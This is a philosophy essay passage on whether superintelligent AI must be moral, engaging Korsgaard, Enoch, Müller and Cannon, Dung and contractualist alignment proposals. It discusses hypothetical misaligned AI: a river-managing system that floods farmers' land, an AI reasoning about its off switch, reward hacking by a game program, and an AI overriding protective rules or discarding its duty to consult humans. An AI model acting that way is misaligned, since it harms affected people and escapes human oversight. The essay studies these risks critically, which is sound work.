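1. A person can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. Once she has asked, she needs an answer before she can go on.
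2. To treat the desire as a reason is to act on a principle. Nobody else can impose a principle on a free will, so she has to give it to herself.
3. Which principle she adopts depends on her practical identity, meaning a description under which she values herself, such as friend, psychiatrist or citizen.
4. She needs some identity of this kind in order to have any reasons at all. If she values anything, she must therefore value herself as a being with this need. Korsgaard calls this valuing one's own humanity.
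5. Reasons are public, as the meanings of words are, so other people's reasons can bind her as her own do.
6. When someone objects to what she is doing, she must therefore stop or offer a reason in return.

Kant, whose argument Korsgaard is adapting, uses "humanity" to mean the capacity to choose one's ends rationally, which an AI might have. Korsgaard also considers alien scientists. She thinks that because they must have asked themselves what they ought to believe, they face problems about reasons much like ours, though they may solve them differently.

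The first four steps do not mention anyone else, and Korsgaard admits that they leave a gap. A principle could cover only the desire of the moment, or only the interests of one's own life, as an egoist's does. Consistency does not close the gap, because even if I must grant that your humanity makes your desires into reasons for you, as mine does for me, we could still be at odds forever. Critics have made this objection to Gewirth's argument, and Korsgaard accepts it. She adds that even a successful argument from consistency would show only that I owe it to myself to treat you well, whereas the aim was to show that I owe it to you.

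The argument then depends on the fifth step. Korsgaard takes it from Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that was in principle impossible to communicate. To mean something by a word, I must be able to use it wrongly, and I could not be wrong about a word that stood for whatever made me feel like saying it. She thinks reasons work the same way, and gives examples. A student asks to talk to a teacher, the teacher has a letter to finish, and they settle on three o'clock the next day. We would naturally say that they reached one decision together. If reasons were private, each would have consulted their own and announced the result, and the two results would merely have happened to match. Or suppose someone is tormenting a stranger, who asks how he would like it. The tormentor realises that he would resent it and would think the other person obliged to stop, so he has to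 admit that he is obliged to stop too.

These examples make it plausible that people can share reasons, but the commitment premise says that every rational agent must. A codebreaker who reads an enemy general's orders understands exactly why he wants the bridge, but she gains no reason to let him have it. Korsgaard replies to egoists that anyone who hears words as words has already acknowledged that the speaker is someone. The codebreaker acknowledges this about the general without changing her plans. The examples are also all about humans, whom Korsgaard describes as deeply social animals. A person has to make an effort to keep walking when somebody calls her name. An AI might understand the farmers' protests perfectly and carry on without effort.

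In a footnote, Korsgaard makes the weaker claim that other people's demands come up for consideration as possible reasons. If this were true of an AI, it would at least have to consider the farmers' objection before rejecting it. That is close to what mutual justification requires, but the argument doesn't show that the claim would be true of an AI.

Korsgaard's readers have kept raising the same difficulty. In *Valuing Our Humanity* (2021), she reports that they could not see why someone should not value only their own humanity. Bagnoli (2021), in *The Sources and Stances of Moral Normativity*, finds a tension in Korsgaard's account of where our obligations to others come from, and doubts that a single deliberator's point of view is the best place to look for them. Contractualists have reason to sympathise with this doubt, because they start with two parties.

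### An agent that doesn't care about being an agent

Enoch objects to the whole strategy. According to *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution*, a review of her later book, Korsgaard holds that to act is to constitute yourself as the cause of some end. In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) imagines someone who accepts that agents must have this aim but is happy not to be an agent. He would instead be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without whatever commits agents to moral norms.

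Enoch compares agency with chess. The rules of chess determine the correct move, but they give you no reason to make it unless you have a reason to play. If the building is about to collapse, you should leave. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, explains that on Enoch's view constitutivists can establish only what people should do if they have a reason to be agents. They cannot show that anyone has such a reason, because every reason they can offer applies only to people who are already agents.

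Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, we act as agents whenever we do anything on purpose. Second, we can stop playing chess while we consider whether to continue, but we are still exercising agency when we consider whether to go on being agents, because considering reasons is part of what agents do. A shmagent who asks for a reason is therefore already taking part in the activity he claims not to care about.

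Silverstein thinks "inescapable" is the wrong word, since people escape from agency every night by falling asleep. A person can leave agency deliberately only by acting, but that does not make it inescapable, just as people can leave an office even though they have to do something in it to get out. He defends constitutivism by arguing that only agents can ask what they have reason to do, so no question about reasons remains that would require some other standard. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent.

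These are good replies to someone who asks for a reason. But the orthogonality thesis is about which systems could exist, and a system can exist even if its position cannot be defended in argument. Ferrero himself grants that there can be beings completely indifferent to agency. Suppose the AI that manages the river plans decades ahead and predicts every protest, but never considers whether its goal is worth pursuing. A constitutivist can say that it is not an agent in the full sense, and so is no counterexample to the commitment premise. That is correct by her definition, but the premise then doesn't apply to the machine the farmers have most reason to fear.

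### Two senses of "intelligence"

Whether such a machine would count as superintelligent depends on what intelligence is. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish two senses of the word. Instrumental intelligence is skill at finding means to a given goal, and it is the sense Bostrom specifies when he states the orthogonality thesis. General intelligence is the kind humans have, and it includes the ability to ask whether a task is worth doing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

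Müller and Cannon argue that the usual case for regarding AI as a threat to human survival confuses general intelligence with instrumental intelligence. When people say that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, like ours but far more capable. When they say that it could have any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence. Each claim may be true in its own sense of "intelligence", but then the two can't serve as premises of one argument.

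Müller and Cannon illustrate their point with an imaginary descendant of the Go program AlphaGo. Those who fear such a program suppose that it could think of bribing its opponent, or notice that it cannot win if someone turns it off, but could not think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this arbitrary, because they see no reason why a program that can consider bribery would not also consider whether winning is important.

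But the program thinks about the off switch because being switched off would affect its chances of winning. Whether winning matters has no effect on those chances, so a system that searched only for ways to win would have no reason to ask about it. Müller and Cannon are right that it might need to understand ethical thought to predict people, but it could treat what it learned as information about its opponents. They also point out that humans reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. This shows that general intelligence allows such reflection, but the commitment premise makes the stronger claim that every fully rational agent who reflected would arrive at the same commitment.

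If "fully rational" means only that an agent takes the best means to its goals, nothing supports the commitment premise of the three-step argument. If it also covers reflection on those goals, the premise is at least arguable, but a being could then be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense without being fully rational. In that case, the premise and the orthogonality thesis could both be true, because they would be about different agents.

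### Knowing what is right without wanting to do it

Even an AI that reflected and reached the right answer might not act on it. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence would be the best moral reasoner there is. It could write excellent papers on ethics. But if its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would have no motive to act on their conclusions, and none to replace its goal with a better one, since that would normally lead to fewer paperclips.

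Dung expects the objection that people change their final goals. He suggests that our real final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Hunger strikers are a difficulty for this suggestion, because they still feel hungry but have put something else first. A being with several final goals can apparently reorder them, while a being with only one has no other goal to put first. Dung's argument is therefore more convincing for a machine that wants only paperclips than for one whose training has left it with many aims.

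Dung also considers an argument from metaethics, which he takes from Olle Häggström. Its premises are that there are objective moral truths, that we can know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it (moral internalism). Together they seem to imply that a superintelligence would know what was right and be motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks believers in objective truths are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

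In any case, he argues, internalism does not have this implication. It is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. Suppose an AI announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. An internalist can accept that this is possible and say that the AI did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, perhaps because it used the words without fully meaning them. As Dung remarks, "This is not comforting." The constitutivist's reply about the river system had the same defect, since it changed the description of the machine but not its behaviour.

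Korsgaard's view allows for an agent that sees what it ought to do and doesn't do it. She says that reflection has authority over us but not irresistible power, and that when we act against it, we punish ourselves with guilt and regret. An AI might have nothing like guilt. It would then be less than fully rational by her standard, but it might manage a river just as well.

Dung finds some support for orthogonality in how engineers train AI. In reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and the system learns to maximize it. Systems have become very good at earning pointless rewards. One program, for example, learned to score in a video game by moving in circles indefinitely. Dung leaves open whether an arbitrary reward could produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would have, and whether the point extends to systems trained in other ways.

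The philosopher Peter Railton suspects that learning to notice what matters morally and learning to notice other things depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence. This is a better reason for hope than the argument from rationality, because it concerns how minds develop. But it makes moral ability likely, not inevitable, and sensitivity to people's feelings can also be used to swindle them.

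The commitment premise looks doubtful for artificial agents. Korsgaard's argument is strongest for those who already see themselves as one person among others, and nobody has shown that a very intelligent machine must see itself that way. But the premise may still be true, and if it is, it matters a great deal who the participants are.

### The three thresholds compared

To keep the comparison simple, we will count the commitment premise as true only if great intelligence brings the commitment with it and the AI acts on that commitment.

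If the threshold is fixed, the membership premise holds and only the commitment premise is in question. A proof of the commitment premise would then show both that the orthogonality thesis is false and that a superintelligence would have to answer to us.

If the threshold is relative and humans fall below it, the membership premise is false. The commitment premise might still be true, in which case a superintelligence's intelligence would prevent it from pursuing any goal that required ignoring its peers. For example, a hundred AIs along the river might never divert water from one another without an explanation, and might abandon any plan to which one of them has a reasonable objection. They could still agree, after a scrupulous discussion in which nobody speaks for the farmers, to flood the valley. Ancient Athens was a little like this, since its citizens argued as equals about how to live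 while owning slaves.

The AIs in the example are a counterexample to the orthogonality thesis, since their intelligence has restricted their goals. But given the relative threshold, humans are not necessarily safe even if the thesis is false. People who hope that a superintelligence would be moral tend to assume that it would be moral towards us, which needs a separate argument.

If a superintelligence had no peers, a relative threshold would make it the only participant, so it would owe justification to nobody but itself. The commitment premise would be true of it but have no effect. It could therefore be free to pursue almost any goal until engineers switched on a second superintelligence, whose objections it would then have to consider.

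If there is a second threshold above the human one, the membership premise and the conclusion still hold, but the conclusion protects humans less. A superintelligence could not have a goal that required it to refuse the farmers an answer, but it could have one that required taking their land, as long as it could show that, counting its higher standing, it would lose more without the land than they would.

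| Threshold | If the commitment premise is true | If the commitment premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The AI must justify its conduct to humans, so its intelligence protects them | Humans have a claim to justification, but the AI may be rational and ignore it |
| Relative, with humans below it | The AI must justify its conduct to its peers, if it has any, and humans get nothing from this | Humans have no claim as participants, and reason does not restrict the AI's goals in this way |
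| Second, above humans | The AI must give humans reasons, but may count their losses for less than its own | Humans have a claim to reasons on unequal terms, and the AI may ignore even that |

The right-hand column shows only that one argument against the orthogonality thesis fails if the commitment premise is false. The thesis could still be false, since Railton's suggestion or another argument might still succeed. It also doesn't follow that the AI may treat the farmers as it likes. A contractualist can hold that the AI wrongs them by ignoring their claim even if it makes no mistake in reasoning, just as a burglar may be perfectly rational and still do wrong.

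### An example with probabilities

As an invented example, suppose someone gives the commitment premise a probability of 0.3 and the membership premise 0.6, and treats them as independent. The probability that both are true is then 0.18.

| Commitment premise | Membership premise | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | The argument protects humans |
| True | False | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | Intelligence constrains goals, but does not protect humans by this route |
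| False | True or false | 0.7 | The argument does not constrain the AI's goals |

The chance that intelligence constrains goals is 0.3, and if it does, the chance that the constraint does nothing for humans is 0.4. The argument therefore has a 0.18 chance of protecting us. A person who became certain of the commitment premise should raise that chance only to 0.6. If a third of the 0.6 came from the possibility of a second threshold, then 0.06 of the 0.18 would be weaker protection, in which humans get reasons but may still lose out.

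The two premises are probably not independent. Suppose the commitment premise is true for the reason Korsgaard gives, that nobody can understand another's words and treat them as noise. The AI would understand the farmers easily, so her argument would make them participants too. Someone who found it convincing might put the chance of membership at 0.9 if the commitment premise was true. The chance that the argument protects humans would then be 0.27, and the chance of a constraint that left them out only 0.03. (To keep membership at 0.6 overall, she would have to put it at about 0.47 if the commitment premise was false.)

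A different defence of the commitment premise could have the opposite effect. Perhaps rational agents must justify themselves only to those whose criticism could improve their reasoning. An AI would then have to justify itself to its peers, who could find its mistakes, but hardly at all to the farmers. We would therefore need to know why a superintelligence would be moral, as well as whether it would be, because the reason may determine whom its morality covers.

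### The threshold that the AI accepts

An AI acts on the threshold it accepts. The argument so far has assumed that this is the correct threshold, but the AI may be mistaken. If the threshold is fixed and the AI believes it is relative, the AI may conscientiously justify the flood to its peers and never consider the farmers. The farmers will still get their answer if the AI mistakenly believes that a relative threshold is fixed.

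A fully rational agent can still make such a mistake, because misleading evidence can make it wrong about morality as about anything else. The exception is if full rationality includes knowing every moral truth. But then the commitment premise would apply only to agents with perfect moral knowledge, and we could not assume that any real superintelligence was one of them.

Korsgaard's account suggests how the mistake might come about. The law an agent gives itself depends on how it thinks of itself, for example as a member of a family, an ethnic group or a nation. An AI might think of itself first as one of the superhuman reasoners, and accept only that group's law. Korsgaard replies to people who do this that if they argue that human beings need ties to particular communities, they are appealing to what all human beings need, and so relying on an identity they share with everyone. Likewise,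 if the AI valued its group because reflective beings need some identity to live by, it would be relying on a need that the farmers have too. But if it belonged to the group without ever asking why that mattered, the reply would not apply.

The farmers' safety depends on the threshold the AI accepts. The correct threshold still matters, because it determines whether the farmers have a complaint if the AI ignores them. It may also influence what the AI comes to believe, if good arguments tend to persuade good reasoners. An AI that was unsure might hedge by explaining itself to the farmers, since wrongly including them would waste only a little time, while wrongly excluding them would mean flooding the land of people who were owed an explanation. But an AI would have reason to hedge only if it cared about avoiding wrongdoing, and that depends on its goals.

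### Building an AI that treats humans as parties

The orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence. It is usually presented as bad news, but if it is true, a superintelligence could also have the final goal of acting only in ways it can justify to humans. Its designers would not have to prove that reason requires this goal. They also would not have to settle the correct threshold for participation, because the AI would be designed to treat humans as participants.

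Levine and colleagues come closest to a blueprint. To choose between a rule, a simulated negotiation and a real one, their AI would pick the method *m* that maximised

E[ ∏ Δuᵢ(*x*ₘ) − C(*m*, *x*ₘ) ].

Here *x*ₘ is the arrangement the method leads to, the product is again of the parties' gains, and C measures the computation, time and trouble of asking people that the method requires. Suppose the AI expects a benefit of 90 from simulating the farmers' side of a negotiation, with a C of 5, and a benefit of 100 from asking them, with a C of 20. Simulating gives 85 and asking gives 80, so the AI simulates. If the benefits are ten times as large and C stays the same for each method, simulating gives 895 and asking gives 980, so the AI asks.

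This is sensible when a household robot has to decide whether to move a neighbour's bicycle. It is incomplete for the farmers, because the formula gives the AI a reason to consult them only when their answers would improve the result enough to justify the effort of asking. The better a superhuman reasoner became at predicting their answers, the less reason it would have to ask. Levine and colleagues say that real bargaining is particularly important in new situations with many parties, and mention citizens' assemblies as a model. But if people have a claim to take part, the AI owes it to them to ask, and a designer would have to make asking a requirement instead of weighing the effort against the benefit.

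Levine and colleagues tested a small part of the proposal by giving four AI models different instructions. The main set had 240 cases like those an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when the colleague who owns it is out of reach. Following the usual rule was right in half of the cases, and in the other half everyone would gain if the AI broke it. Models told to follow rules did well on the first half and badly on the second. Models that simulated a negotiation were nearly perfect on both but wrote the longest answers, and models that first chose between the two methods fell in between on length and accuracy.

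However, the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves and based them on what a simulated negotiation ought to conclude, so it is not very surprising that models did well when told to simulate one. In the hard cases, an AI is also rewarded for setting aside a rule that protects someone because it judges that the person would have agreed. This is harmless if the judgment is right, but an AI that was too confident about what the farmers would accept could use the same reasoning to open the gate.

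A deeper problem with measuring gains from where the parties would be without an agreement is that it favors a party that can take what it wants by force. Suppose the AI and the farmers have 100 units of water to divide, and neither would get any without an agreement. If *f* is the farmers' share, the product of the gains is (100 − *f*) × *f*, which is largest when each side gets 50. Now suppose the AI could take 90 units by force and leave the farmers with none. Its gain is only what it gets beyond 90, so the product becomes (10 − *f*) × *f*, and the best agreement gives the farmers 5. They lose nine tenths of their share because the AI became able to rob them. The same would happen if a company were the strong party and the AI were only an arbitrator.

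*Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* (2026), by Gabriel and Franklin, is a commentary on *Resource-rational contractualism* (2024), an article by Levine, Chater and colleagues about the psychology behind the alignment proposal. Gabriel and Franklin, who both helped design that proposal, ask how far the approach captures what philosophers have meant by contractualism. They suggest a modified version centred on impartial deliberation, both for choosing the principles that AI should follow and for guiding its moral thinking. Impartial deliberators dividing the water would have no reason to count the AI's power to seize 90 units in its favour. They might still give it more than half if it needed more, but they would look for a reason that the farmers could also accept.

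With this change the design would be closer to Scanlon's theory than to Hobbes's. It would also need a rule about whose objections count and how much. Levine and colleagues suggest that equal weights are a reasonable default when an AI uses fixed weights for people's welfare, though designers could adjust them to suit the system's function. A designer who gave an AI's interests twice the weight of a human's would be building in a second threshold without arguing for it.

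Such a design might not last. Korsgaard describes a lawyer whose late client left his money to medical research. The lawyer then finds a later will that leaves it to a worthless nephew, and she could destroy this will without anyone knowing. The thought disgusts her, but she has read Hume and believes that people feel this disgust only because dishonesty usually does harm. This time it would do good, so she no longer thinks her disgust is a good reason, and she would get rid of it if she could. An AI might similarly conclude that its designers had taught it to consult humans because consultation usually prevents mistakes, and that this time there was no mistake to prevent.

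Dung's argument is somewhat reassuring here. If the AI consulted humans only as a means to good results, it would stop once consulting them no longer improved the results. But if answering to humans was one of its final goals, it would have no more motive to remove that goal than the paperclip maker has to lose interest in paperclips. It would be difficult to give the AI exactly that goal, because a system rewarded whenever people accepted its explanations might learn to want acceptance instead, just as the program that moved in circles learned exactly what its reward encouraged. And if the AI had other final goals, it might come to rank them above answering to humans, as hunger strikers rank a cause above eating.

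An AI built in this way could be rational even if the threshold was relative and the commitment premise true. It would be committed to justifying its conduct to its peers, but it could answer to others as well without violating that commitment. Its peers might object if giving the farmers a share of the river reduced their own. The AI would then have to defend its concern for humans to peers who did not share it, and under a relative threshold it could not do so by saying that humans were participants. It could still say that the farmers suffer when their wells run dry, or that it had promised them the water.
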